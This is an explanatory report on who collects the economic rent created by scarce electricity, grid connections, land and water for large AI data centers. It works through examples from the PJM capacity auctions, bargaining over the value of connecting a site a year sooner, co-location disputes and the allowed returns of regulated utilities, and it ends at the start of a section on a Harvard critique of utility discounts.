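# Who gains from scarce electricity, water and grid access for AI data centers

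## What rent means, and how a data center gets land, power and water

An AI data center is a building or campus full of chips that train AI models and answer users' requests. Most data centers are modest in size, but the ones that strain power systems draw a hundred megawatts or more, and the biggest campuses under construction will need over a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the United States, they arrived after nearly two decades of almost no growth in electricity demand. Developers now compete for sites that have power, a grid connection, cooling water and permission to build. These sites are scarce, so whoever controls one can charge more for it than it costs to supply. Who ends up with the extra money is disputed, and the answer depends partly on economics and partly on the details of how a project gets built.

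### Rent, returns and incidence

Economists call the extra money *economic rent*, meaning the part of a payment to an asset's owner above the minimum that would keep the asset in its present use. Suppose a farmer pays $300 an acre to lease a field for corn, and the owner's next-best offer is $200 from a neighbor who wants to graze cattle. The owner would leave the field in corn for anything above $200, so only $100 of what we would ordinarily call the $300 rent is economic rent.

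*Scarcity rent* is economic rent that arises because supply cannot expand to meet demand at the current price. A parking lot beside a stadium might cover its costs at $10 a car but charge $50 on game days, because it has 200 spaces and a thousand drivers want one. The extra $40 is scarcity rent. If someone can build a garage across the road within two years, it is also a *quasi-rent*, which lasts only until new supply arrives.

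*Incidence* means who ultimately bears a cost or keeps a gain, regardless of who pays or receives it first. Suppose a city charges the owner of a parking lot a $5 tax for every parked car. The owner already charges the highest price that will fill the lot, so raising it would leave spaces empty, and the tax comes out of the owner's rent. In a town with spare parking, where lots charge only enough to cover their costs, owners would add the tax to the price and drivers would bear it.

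An investment earns rent only when it returns more than the minimum needed to attract the money. An investor who puts $100 million into a power line wants compensation for the risk and for giving up other investments. If that minimum is 8 percent, then $8 million a year is a cost of having the line, and only earnings above that are rent. In practice, rent is hard to measure because nobody can observe the least an investor would accept. State regulators have to estimate it whenever they set a utility's allowed return, the profit rate on shareholders' money that they build into its prices.

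### From the land purchase to the water main

A developer who wants to run 100 megawatts of computing equipment needs about 114 megawatts from the grid, because cooling and electrical losses add about 14 percent on the assumptions of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two Texas campuses that fit 100 megawatts on roughly 90 acres. The buildings and chips would cost around $3.8 billion, based on the $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

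The landowner is the first person who can refuse a data center and the first to get paid. Developers choose land for its access to power. Jerry Poon, an engineer who works on large power projects, told Quartz that electricity comes first, along with water and fiber-optic cable, and that "everything else is secondary." Buyers often use shell companies and non-disclosure agreements, which, among other things, keep a seller from learning that the land is worth far more to this buyer than to any farmer. A site that already has a grid connection, or a firm promise of one, sells as *powered land*, and its owner usually knows why it is valuable.

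Next, a county board or city council decides under zoning rules whether the land may hold a data center, and it can refuse or attach conditions. The host government gets its money later, mainly through property tax. According to studies reviewed in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026), this tax covers a large share of the local budget in some places. The same review reports that communities have blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars.

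A developer who plans to burn gas on site also needs an air permit from an environmental regulator. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) notes that this can take a year or more even in Texas. It also describes how Elon Musk's company xAI chose a site on a state border and built its gas plant in Mississippi when Tennessee could not deliver a permit in time.

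Meanwhile the developer asks the local utility for a connection, often before buying the land. Engineers at the utility, and in many regions at the regional grid operator, study whether nearby lines and substations can carry the load and what new equipment would be needed. The developer generally pays for the study. The waiting list for these studies and for permission to connect is called the *interconnection queue*, and it has traditionally been first come, first served. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) notes that because utilities compare the request with spare capacity, they can turn away a data center that would have agreed to cut its use at busy hours.

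Queues also attract speculators, because a place near the front is valuable in itself. In mid-2024 one utility, AEP Ohio, had requests for 35 gigawatts, and Pandey and colleagues report that 68 percent of the requests were made without control of any land.

If the study's results are favorable, the utility offers a connection agreement. The terms are strict for a *large load*, a customer whose demand is big enough to need its own grid studies. Ben Hertz-Shargel of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reviewed about 20 sets of these terms. He told the research institute Resources for the Future that they cover how long the customer must stay (10, 15 or even 20 years), how much collateral it must post in case it backs out, and how fast it must ramp up to the amount of power it requested. He found no consensus on what counts as large, with cutoffs ranging from 5 to 200 megawatts. Dominion Energy in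 Virginia proposed 25 megawatts, and Georgia Power proposed 100.

The utility can refuse at this stage or take a long time, and the state's utility commission has to approve the terms. The utility gets paid, and so do the makers of transformers and circuit breakers. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that these manufacturers have order backlogs of several years. Some developers have ended up with a finished data center and no power line to it.

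A grid connection lets a data center draw power, but someone still has to generate it. The United States has two systems for this. In much of the Southeast, and in parts of the Midwest and West, a single utility owns the power plants, transmission lines and local wires, and a data center in its territory usually cannot buy power elsewhere. For example, to serve Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the state commission approved three gas-fired units totaling about 2.26 gigawatts, plus up to 1.5 gigawatts of solar, for the utility Entergy Louisiana. Meta's contract covers the revenue Entergy needs to pay for them. Under this system, the utility and the commission can turn down a plan to supply a data center, and the utility receives the money.

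In Texas and much of the Northeast and mid-Atlantic, the states broke up this arrangement. Independent companies own most of the power plants and sell into a wholesale market, while separate, regulated companies own the wires. A data center pays the wires company for delivery and buys its power at a market price. No single generator can refuse it, and the money goes to whichever plants run. In PJM, the operator of the largest US grid and power market, serving 13 states and Washington, D.C., plants also earn money from a *capacity auction*, in which they commit years ahead to be available when demand is highest. Texas has no such auction. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and the developer Crusoe are building in Abilene, Texas, combines a grid connection with roughly 360 megawatts of its own gas turbines. The two systems overlap in places such as Virginia, where Dominion owns both plants and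 wires but also belongs to PJM.

A data center also needs water, and in the dry West this may determine where it is built. A city water department or a water district can refuse to serve the project. A state agency often has to approve the developer's plans to pump groundwater or buy a right to river water. The developer pays the supplier or whoever held the right. Cooling a large facility can take hundreds of thousands to millions of gallons a day, but Ma's review finds that developers frequently put access to power ahead of concerns about water.

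### Who regulates what

Local boards decide land use but have no say over electricity prices, except where a city owns its utility. Many rural projects fall in the territory of electric cooperatives. Customers own these cooperatives and elect their boards, which set the cooperatives' prices in most states.

State commissions regulate the investor-owned utilities that serve most Americans. Every few years a utility files a *rate case*, in which it asks the commission to approve its spending, allowed return and prices. Consumer advocates and large customers can contest the request. The commission also sets the rules for *cost allocation*, the division of the utility's total costs among classes of customers. Where utilities own their power plants, the commission decides which ones they may build.

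The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Most of Texas is outside its jurisdiction because the main Texas grid is largely separate from neighboring grids. FERC's powers matter most for *co-location*, where a data center is located at a power plant and connects directly to it. FERC (2026) defines co-located load in PJM as load connected on the plant's side of the point where the plant meets the transmission system.

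The split between state and federal regulation doesn't clearly settle who oversees the connection of large loads. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a rule on how loads above 20 megawatts (the threshold on FERC's page for the proceeding) connect to the transmission system. State regulators objected that this would take over part of their job. In June 2026 FERC took a narrower step, ordering six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. It expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over the connections themselves, according to the law firm White & Case. States kept their authority over which power plants to choose, where loads connect and what retail customers pay. A developer therefore still needs the local utility's agreement and still pays that utility at prices the state approves.

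### Why speed sets the price

Xie and colleagues estimate that building a large data center often takes 12 to 24 months, while new power plants and transmission lines take three to seven years. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites International Energy Agency ranges of one to three years for data centers and five to fifteen years for new grid infrastructure. While that gap lasts, anyone who already has power has something that others cannot quickly build, however much they spend.

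The price of electricity has little effect on the total cost of a data center. On Epoch AI's assumptions (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment running at 71 percent of capacity), a megawatt of computing equipment uses about $0.6 million of electricity a year. Owning and running that megawatt costs $8.5 million a year in total, mostly for servers. Doubling the power price would add about 7 percent to that total, whereas a year's delay would mean the developer loses a year of business.

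Newkirk and colleagues modeled this trade-off by comparing grid power with three kinds of private supply across the continental United States. To each option's cost, they added the rental value of the computing that a developer loses while waiting for power. A private solar and battery system running on direct current was rarely the cheapest source of power. In West Texas, its electricity cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 5.5 cents for industrial grid power in Houston. Yet with waiting time included, it had the lowest total cost in 85 percent of locations, because it took two years to build. If gas plants took three years instead of about four, that share fell to 55 percent.

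These shares depend on a weak estimate of how long data centers wait for a grid connection. The model uses waits from the queues for power plants because comparable figures for data centers weren't available. The broader result looks more robust. At the median location, solar is still better than waiting for the grid even if an hour on one AI chip is worth $1.61, a third less than the $2.40 market rate in the model.

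### What a year is worth

How much, then, would the developer of the 100-megawatt project pay to connect one year sooner? In November 2025 IREN, a company with a large campus in Childress, Texas, announced a five-year contract to supply Microsoft with 200 megawatts of AI computing for about $1.94 billion a year. That is $9.7 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's $8.5 million yearly cost already includes an ordinary return for investors, so the difference, $1.2 million per megawatt, is surplus. Connecting a year sooner adds one year of business at the front and leaves the later years as they were. For 100 megawatts, the most the developer would pay is therefore

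100 × ($9.7 million − $8.5 million) = $120 million.

The value of the extra year is very sensitive to the price of computing. By August 2026 Nebius, another company that rents out AI chips, had signed four large contracts at $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year, according to Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom*, and was negotiating short, urgent jobs at twice that. With costs unchanged, revenue of $20 million to $25 million per megawatt would make the extra year worth $1.15 billion to $1.65 billion. Revenue per megawatt has a little more than doubled, but the surplus has grown about tenfold or more, because rent is what remains after costs.

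Those deals were well above normal even for Nebius. The Energy Mag gives a base of about $12 million per megawatt across Nebius's 2026 capacity, which would put the year at $350 million. Newer chips may also cost more than Epoch AI assumed, and companies do not all count megawatts the same way. The $120 million figure is more consistent because its revenue and cost are both per megawatt of computing equipment.

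Other estimates are higher because they don't subtract the cost of the chips. Pandey and colleagues say that getting 400 megawatts running six months sooner is worth billions, which fits their figure of $10 billion to $12 billion in yearly revenue per gigawatt before costs. Newkirk and colleagues count the full rental price of an idle chip as a loss, which works out to about $16 million per megawatt-year. That is reasonable for a company that already has the chips, but too high for one that can postpone its order.

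Once the developer has paid for the building and the chips, waiting saves only the running costs, about $0.9 million per megawatt. At IREN's price, a year's delay then costs $8.8 million per megawatt, or $880 million for the project, if the chips go out of date as fast when idle as when in use. A county or utility that reopens the terms at that point can demand far more than it could have at the start. Economists call this *hold-up*, which means demanding better terms from someone who has already made an investment that cannot be moved. Chips can be moved if another site has power for them, so $880 million is an upper limit on the loss.

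### Splitting the sum

Go back to the $120 million, and suppose that one landowner has the only site that can connect a year sooner. The owner would otherwise lease it for grazing. Any price between the grazing value and $120 million above it leaves both sides better off than no deal. If V is the most the developer would pay, c the least the owner would accept, and b the owner's share of the bargaining strength (between 0 and 1), then

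price = c + b(V − c),

and b(V − c) is the owner's rent. The standard benchmark, the Nash bargaining solution, gives two equally strong parties half each, so the owner collects $60 million above the grazing value and the developer keeps $60 million.

If a different owner has an equally good site that can connect just as early, the two owners can undercut each other until the price is near the land's grazing value. If the first asks for $60 million, the second can offer $50 million, and the first can drop to $40 million. This competition eliminates the rent, and the developer keeps the full $120 million. A slower rival helps the developer less. If the second site connects six months later than the first, the developer can get half the gain, $60 million, while paying its owner almost nothing. The first owner can then charge at most $60 million for the other six months. If they split that evenly,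 the owner gets $30 million and the developer keeps $90 million.

On-site gas power, like a rival site, can limit what the holder of a grid connection charges. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) puts power from on-site gas engines at $125 per megawatt-hour, compared with $66 from the grid. For a 100-megawatt project running at full capacity all year, the difference is about $59 million, including power for cooling. If the engines arrive in time, the holder of a grid connection can charge no more than that for the extra year, whether computing earns $9.7 million or $25 million a megawatt. But the engines may arrive too late, because Pandey and colleagues put the wait for them at 15 to 24 months.

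Developers can also bid against each other for a site, which pushes the price toward the most that the second-highest bidder would pay. Every gatekeeper draws on the same sum, so if the landowner has already taken $60 million, the county and the water district are bargaining over what remains. The utility controls the scarcest item but, because its prices are regulated, generally cannot sell it to the highest bidder. Much of the value of a cheap connection therefore goes to whoever already holds one or has a place in the queue.

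AI labs may gain as well as developers, because a lab that rents computing can earn much more from it than it pays. Tunguz (2026), an investor, quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that computing costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Some of the difference pays for research, staff and training new models, so not all of it is rent, but that still leaves a large amount for the lab and its suppliers to bargain over.

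At least six groups could collect the surplus. Owners of existing power plants could gain because a shortage raises the market price they all receive. Utility shareholders could gain because they earn an allowed return on the new lines and plants that data centers require. Landowners and holders of grid connections could benefit because a site that is ready now has few substitutes. Host counties and states can tax a building that cannot be moved, although many have given up part of that tax to attract it. In dry regions, whoever controls the water could collect the surplus. Or the technology companies may keep most of it themselves by making sites compete and generating their own power when the grid costs too much.

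## The case that power plant owners gain most

Owners of existing power plants can profit from a data center without selling it anything. In regions with a wholesale market, new demand raises the price that every plant receives, including plants built forty years ago. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, because it publishes the prices and quantities from its capacity auction. At the auction price, the capacity it bought was worth about $2.2 billion for 2024/25 and $16.4 billion for 2028/29. Hardly any of the 2028/29 total was for new plants.

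### How the auction sets a price

PJM starts by forecasting the highest demand it expects in a *delivery year*, which runs from June to May. For 2028/29, the figures in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) imply a peak of about 166,000 megawatts. PJM adds a 20 percent reserve, which brings the target to about 199,000 megawatts of plants. But gas lines freeze, boilers break and the wind drops, so PJM credits each plant only with what it is likely to deliver when shortages are most likely. The average credit is about 78 percent of a plant's full size. PJM multiplies these numbers together to get its target:

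166,000 × 1.20 × 0.783 ≈ 156,000 accredited megawatts.

The auction's prices and quantities are all in accredited megawatts.

Next, PJM draws a demand curve under rules that FERC approves. The curve gives the price PJM will pay for each possible quantity. The price is high when offers fall short of the target and drops steeply once there is more than enough. Households and businesses have no say in the curve, but their electricity suppliers must buy a share of whatever PJM procures, and they pass the cost on.

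Owners then submit offers, each stating the lowest payment for which a plant will promise to be available. Existing plants' offers can often be low because the plants also earn money by selling electricity. Existing plants generally must take part in the auction, and *2026/2027 BRA auction results* (Langbein, 2025) lists a rule change that extended this requirement to existing solar, wind and hydro plants. PJM also limits existing plants' offers if the market depends too heavily on a few large owners, and in the latest auction it found that the whole region did.

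Finally, PJM ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive, finds the price where they meet the demand curve, and pays that price to everyone whose offer it accepts. An old plant that offered $20 gets the same price as a new plant that needed $300.

Suppose a grid has 100 megawatts of existing plants, whose owners would keep them open for $30 per megawatt-day, while a new plant needs $300. If the grid needs 95 megawatts, the price is $30 and customers pay $2,850 a day. If it needs 105 megawatts, five must come from a new plant, so the price rises to $300 and customers pay $31,500 a day. The new plant's owner receives $1,500 of that, and the existing plants' owners receive $30,000. Of that $30,000, $27,000 is economic rent, because the owners would have kept their plants open for $3,000. If nobody can finish a new plant in time, the price rises to the top of the demand curve and the owners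 of existing plants receive all the money.

PJM's recent auctions look a lot like that last case. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25. It then jumped to $269.92 for 2025/26, followed by $329.17, $333.44 and, for 2028/29, $325.00. The last three prices were the highest the rules allowed. The most recent auction bought 138,318 megawatts, so the total was

138,318 × $325 × 365 ≈ $16.4 billion.

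Only about 525 of those megawatts came from new plants or upgrades to old ones. Their owners will receive roughly $62 million, or 0.4 percent of the total. About $830 million more will go to customers who promise to cut their use when power is short. Nearly all the rest will go to plants that were already running or had cleared in earlier auctions. PJM still ended up about 6,800 megawatts short of its target.

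### From revenue to rent

The $16.4 billion overstates what independent plant owners gain. PJM notes in its report that the figure is not the total cost to customers, because some are served by plants their utility owns or by earlier contracts. A utility that owns 1,000 megawatts and needs 1,000 megawatts is selling to itself, so a higher auction price costs it nothing overall. An independent owner that sold its capacity years ago at a fixed price doesn't collect the new price.

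The jump from $28.92 to $269.92 should be read with care because two other things changed at the same time. First, PJM introduced a stricter way of crediting plants. The plants on offer were credited with about 96 percent of their full size in the auction for 2024/25, and about 79 percent a year later. Owners therefore had fewer megawatts to sell, and the payment for an average plant rose a little under eightfold while the price rose ninefold.

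Second, Dominion had been meeting its Virginia territory's capacity needs outside the auction. It rejoined for 2025/26, which made the auction much bigger. Dominion owns many power plants, so part of the new total was money it paid itself.

If all owners would still accept the price they got in 2024/25, the rent in the latest auction would be close to $15 billion a year. That is an upper limit, since some plants couldn't stay open at the old price. Coal plants in particular have been closing, and the coal capacity on offer fell by 3,541 megawatts between the last two auctions. Still, annual capacity payments for an average plant with a full size of 1,000 megawatts rose from about $10 million to about $91 million, and its costs are unlikely to have risen by nearly that much.

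### How much of the increase comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent body that reviews PJM's markets (usually called the market monitor), has tried to isolate the effect of data centers on auction payments. It removes data centers from the demand forecast for an actual auction, calculates the price that would have resulted, and attributes the difference in total payments to data centers. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts this difference at $29.4 billion over four auctions, or 46 percent of the $63.6 billion total.

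| Delivery year | Data center load in the forecast (megawatts) | Total at the auction price | Amount attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The attributed amount fell by a third even though data center load more than doubled, mainly because the last three auctions had both a maximum and a minimum price. The maximum limited actual payments, while the minimum propped up the payments calculated for a market without data centers. For 2026/27, the monitor calculated that payments without data centers would have been $8.9 billion, only about 2 percent more than the minimum price would have produced on the quantity PJM actually bought.

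Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025) repeats the calculation for that year without either limit. The result is $19.3 billion with data centers and $5.1 billion without them, so their effect is $14.2 billion, almost twice the official figure.

About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers in the 2027/28 auction is for projects that could come online by then but haven't been built, according to Utility Dive. Plant owners still get paid if those projects never open. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM in November 2026 to postpone its December auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast.

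The figure for 2028/29 is harder to check than the earlier ones. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive in July that the full analysis would come out in a few weeks. The monitor's half-year report in August repeated the $29.4 billion total, according to Utility Dive (2026), but a separate full report on the auction was hard to find in early December. The monitor also wants PJM to buy capacity for data centers in a separate auction, though that policy position isn't a reason to dismiss its numbers. It has published detailed results of its reruns for the earlier auctions.

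Even without data centers, the latest auction would have totaled about $10.1 billion, more than four times the total for 2024/25. The minimum price alone would account for about $8.8 billion of that. The $10.1 billion therefore mostly reflects how well the current rules protect plant owners, rather than how tight the market would be without data centers.

### What the price caps saved

The price limits began as a political bargain. In December 2024 Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, filed a complaint with FERC arguing that the auction's maximum price was unreasonably high. PJM settled with him, agreeing to keep the price between about $175 and about $325 per megawatt-day for the next two auctions. In April 2026, according to PJM, FERC approved the same arrangement for two more auctions.

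Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) estimates that the cap saved buyers $3.2 billion for 2026/27 and $9.9 billion for 2027/28. For 2028/29, PJM's own simulation without the limits produced a price of $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in the part of Illinois around Chicago, and raised the total by $13.3 billion. The three estimates add up to about $26 billion. As with the auction totals, utilities with their own plants would have paid some of that to themselves.

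PJM's simulation also shows how rent works. Without the cap, the auction would have bought only 77 more megawatts, and nearly all of the extra $13.3 billion would have gone to plants that had already agreed to supply power for $325 or less.

An important limitation, which PJM points out, is that the simulation uses the offers owners actually made. If owners had expected a higher price, some might have offered differently, and more projects might have come forward. PJM warns in its report that a cap can reduce investment, but a simulation based on existing offers can't show by how much.

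The bargain also gave owners a minimum price of $175, about six times what they received for 2024/25. They would get at least that for as long as the arrangement lasts, even if the expected data center demand never appeared and PJM cut its forecasts sharply.

### Whether PJM undercounts its own plants

In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis blame PJM's calculations for much of the cost. They spent six months reconstructing the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they conclude that PJM underestimates the capacity of its existing plants by about 4 gigawatts. They say the model ignores the extra power that gas turbines produce in cold air and gives too little credit for the work owners have done to protect plants from freezing since Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

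Because the demand curve is so steep, a small error in the count can be very expensive. Boswall and colleagues estimate that better modeling would have saved $6.7 billion in the auction for 2025/26, while reducing the power PJM bought by only 14 megawatts. For 2026/27, they estimate savings of $4.9 billion.

This is difficult to judge from outside, and SemiAnalysis sells access to the model behind the estimate. When the market monitor criticized PJM's method in 2024, PJM replied that an alternative approach would have pushed the 2025/26 auction to its maximum price, and that the monitor was ignoring some of its own earlier recommendations.

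The latest auction shows how much the crediting rules matter. The gas capacity on offer rose by 5,550 megawatts, more than ten times the amount of new and upgraded capacity. This was largely because PJM gave gas plants more credit, though some plants also switched fuels or returned after being excused from the previous auction. But PJM was still about as far below its target as before. Its formula multiplies the target by the average credit, so the target rises when plants get more credit. The target rose by about 3,600 megawatts, and growth in demand explains only about 1,300 of that. Higher credits would therefore shrink the shortage only if PJM's model also showed that the region needed a smaller reserve.

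The SemiAnalysis estimate and the monitor's can't be added together. For 2025/26, the monitor attributes $9.3 billion to data centers and SemiAnalysis attributes $6.7 billion to bad modeling. The sum is $16 billion, more than the auction's total of $14.7 billion. Each calculation removes one cause and leaves everything else in place. When two causes are needed to push the price up, removing either one brings it down, so each can look responsible for most of the same increase.

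Existing plants collect the money whether the shortage is real or partly a product of PJM's model. Boswall and colleagues say PJM runs the only capacity market in the world that doesn't distinguish new plants from existing ones, so the premium needed to attract a new plant goes to the whole fleet. If they are right about the model, PJM could remove some of the rent by correcting it, without anyone building a power plant.

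### The owners' defense

The case for the plant owners is that high prices are working as intended. When supply is short, they should keep old plants running and encourage investors to build new ones. A plant that runs only on the hottest and coldest days may not earn enough from selling electricity to stay open, and the capacity auction exists partly to make up the difference.

There is some evidence that high prices bring in more supply. The auction for 2026/27 brought in 2,668 megawatts of new and upgraded capacity, and PJM said when it announced the results that supply had responded to the price signal. The benefit of keeping an old plant open is also easy to miss, because it doesn't count as new capacity.

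But new and upgraded capacity fell to 774 megawatts in the next auction and 525 in the one after that, according to Power Magazine, while the price stayed at its maximum. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the current system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity" and warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

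PJM used to hold the auction more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the latest one about 23 months ahead. Most developers can't plan, permit and build a large gas plant in that time, so a high price for 2028/29 mainly rewards plants that already exist.

The other problem is that the auction sets the price for only one year. Boswall and colleagues put the cost of 3.8 gigawatts of new gas plants at about $10 billion, or $2.6 million per megawatt. At $325 per megawatt-day, a megawatt earns about $119,000 a year in capacity payments. Covering the construction cost would take 22 years of payments at that level, before counting interest or any profit from selling electricity, and an investor can be sure of only the first year's payment.

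In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) similarly find that one-year prices are not enough to bring in new plants. Developers also face permitting delays, expensive equipment, uncertain demand and the possibility that PJM will change the rules again. PJM said much the same in its own May 2026 report.

This result complicates the owners' argument, because the same $325 is a windfall for a plant that has already paid off its construction costs but a weak incentive to build a new one. The argument is stronger for old coal and gas plants that might otherwise close than for plants that would make money without the capacity payment.

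The owners are probably right that the price caps weaken the incentive further, because investors who see governments step in whenever prices rise will expect them to do it again. However, removing the caps would mean paying every plant the higher price in the hope of attracting a small amount of new supply. A long-term contract offered only to new plants would cost far less for each megawatt it added, although customers would bear more of the risk if the expected demand never arrived.

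### Selling directly to technology companies

Owners can also sell to a technology company under a long-term contract. A high auction price helps them here too, because it raises what they would earn by turning the deal down. For a nuclear plant running around the clock, an auction price of $325 per megawatt-day is worth about $13.50 per accredited megawatt-hour, compared with $1.20 at the 2024/25 price.

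Buyers may be willing to pay well above the market price, up to about $125 per megawatt-hour, which is what Modo Energy estimates on-site gas power costs. Companies rarely publish these contract prices, so it is hard to know how much of the difference goes to the plant owners.

The best-known dispute over such a deal concerns Talen Energy, which operates the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 2024 Talen sold Amazon a data center campus next to the plant for $650 million and agreed to supply it with power directly. Co-location is attractive partly because the power might be exempt from the usual charges for using the grid.

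PJM asked FERC to let the plant send as much as 480 megawatts directly to the campus, up from 300. Two large utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected. They argued that the data center would still depend on the grid, and that other customers could have to pay up to $140 million a year in its place. That figure is high but not absurd. At PJM's average transmission cost in the first half of 2026, $19.88 per megawatt-hour, a 480-megawatt data center running all year would owe about $84 million.

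FERC rejected the increase in November 2024 by two votes to one. Talen and Amazon then rewrote the deal and announced the new version in June 2025. Talen will supply up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042, and the power will travel over the grid, with the usual transmission charges. Although Talen lost the argument over co-location, its new contract is for four times the 480 megawatts FERC had refused. This suggests that Amazon most valued a large, reliable supply, and that avoiding grid charges was a bonus.

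In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules unreasonable because they didn't set clear terms for co-located data centers, and it ordered PJM to offer new types of transmission service. A data center could pay for a fixed amount of grid power, smaller than its total demand, and rely on the neighboring plant for the rest. It could also accept service that PJM may interrupt, including as a stopgap during grid upgrades.

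These options make co-location more valuable to plant owners, because a customer that needs less from the grid may be able to connect sooner. They also make it harder for a data center to use the grid as free backup. In April 2026 FERC told PJM to do more work on the framework, according to an E&E News report quoted by Energy Central.

Direct sales don't necessarily add power. When Talen commits an existing reactor to Amazon, the reactor produces what it did before, and the new data center adds to the demand that other plants must meet. Constellation's 2024 agreement with Microsoft is different because it supports the restart of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island. Vistra's January 2026 agreement with Meta covers 2,176 megawatts from nuclear plants that are already running and 433 megawatts from upgrades. Owners of gas plants have made similar deals. Calpine, for example, agreed in 2025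 to supply a data center beside one of its plants in Texas.

### What the owners keep

Plant owners earn money from selling electricity as well as from capacity payments, and electricity prices have also risen. In the first half of 2026, PJM's buyers paid $72.68 per megawatt-hour for energy, up from $49.21 a year earlier, and $19.61 for capacity, up from $6.39. Energy costs rose more in dollar terms.

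Much of the money from higher energy prices goes to fuel suppliers. The monitor's annual report attributes $9.94 of the $16.99 increase in the 2025 energy price to fuel and related costs. Plants that don't burn gas gained much more from the higher prices than plants that do. The monitor estimates that a new plant's earnings from selling energy, after running costs, rose between 2024 and 2025 by 20 percent for an efficient gas plant, 47 percent for a nuclear plant and 142 percent for a coal plant. These estimates are for model plants and leave out capacity payments, but they suggest that owners of nuclear and coal plants had an especially good year.

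It is much less clear how much of this comes from data centers. The monitor says data centers also raise energy prices, but its $29.4 billion figure covers only capacity. Gas prices and cold weather also affect energy prices. In January 2026 the energy cost averaged $155 per megawatt-hour, more than three times its level in April.

A company's reported profits are a poor guide to the rent for similar reasons. They combine plants in several regions, contracts signed before prices rose, and sometimes a business that sells electricity to households. Profits may also grow because the company bought more plants. An investor who buys a plant today pays a price that already reflects the high auction results, and so may earn only an ordinary return. In that case the rent went to whoever owned the plant when prices jumped, even though the new owner now receives the payments.

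## The case that utility shareholders gain most

A regulated utility's shareholders profit when the utility builds things, and data centers have given utilities a reason to build many lines, substations and power plants. The shareholders don't profit from a shortage the way the owners of an independent power plant do, because a regulated utility can't raise its prices when power runs short.

### How building raises profit

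Regulators start by working out how much revenue a utility needs in a year:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × r).

The *rate base* is the value of the utility's investments on which regulators let it earn a return. It rises when the utility builds something and falls as the equipment ages. The rate r is the average of the interest rate on the utility's debt and the allowed return on its shareholders' money, weighted by the share of its funding that comes from each.

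Only the last term contains profit. If a utility spends $10 million on trimming trees, customers pay it back $10 million. If it spends the same amount on a substation, customers repay it over several decades, plus a yearly return on the unpaid balance.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on new power lines. It borrows half at 5 percent and gets the other half from shareholders, at an allowed return of 10 percent. In the first year, customers pay $25 million in interest and $50 million in profit. They also pay $25 million in depreciation if the lines last 40 years, and roughly $13 million for federal income tax on the profit. The total is about $113 million, not counting the cost of running the lines.

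If shareholders would have accepted an 8 percent return, $40 million of their $50 million is the cost of attracting their money and $10 million is rent. The rent shrinks as the lines age but continues for 40 years. Discounted at 8 percent a year, it is worth about $88 million on the day the lines open. If the allowed return were 7 percent, the rent would be negative, and every new line would leave shareholders worse off.

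Plant owners in PJM may be collecting as much as $15 billion of rent in a single year. Under this example's assumptions, utilities would have to build about $170 billion of lines to gain that much over the lines' whole life. But the utilities' gain is steadier, because customers keep paying for a line for decades, while new supply or a fall in demand can end high auction prices.

Utilities' behavior offers some evidence that allowed returns exceed what investors need. In April 2026 a group of utilities asked FERC to exempt at least some major grid upgrades from competitive bidding, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). The group included American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns power lines across much of Wisconsin. If the allowed return only covered what investors need, a utility would lose little by letting another company build the line. The utilities' stated reason was that bidding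 can add months to a project, and such delays do matter when data centers are waiting. Still, the utilities seem unlikely to have pushed for this exemption if the projects earned them no more than investors need.

FERC also gives utilities an extra half a percentage point of return on equity for voluntarily joining a regional grid organization such as PJM. On the $1 billion of lines, the bonus is worth $2.5 million a year, all of it rent if the utility would stay in the organization anyway. Maryland agencies asked FERC in July to end the bonus for several PJM utilities (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, FirstEnergy utilities’ RTO adder targeted by Maryland in FERC complaint*). By September, other New England states had backed a similar complaint from Maine (Howland, 2026, *Other New England states back Maine’s RTO adder complaint*).

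### Martin and Peskoe's argument

In *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard make the broader charge that utilities compete for technology companies by offering them discounts, then recover the cost from everyone else. They call this a "hidden value transfer", a term they take from two other legal scholars, and describe three ways it can happen.

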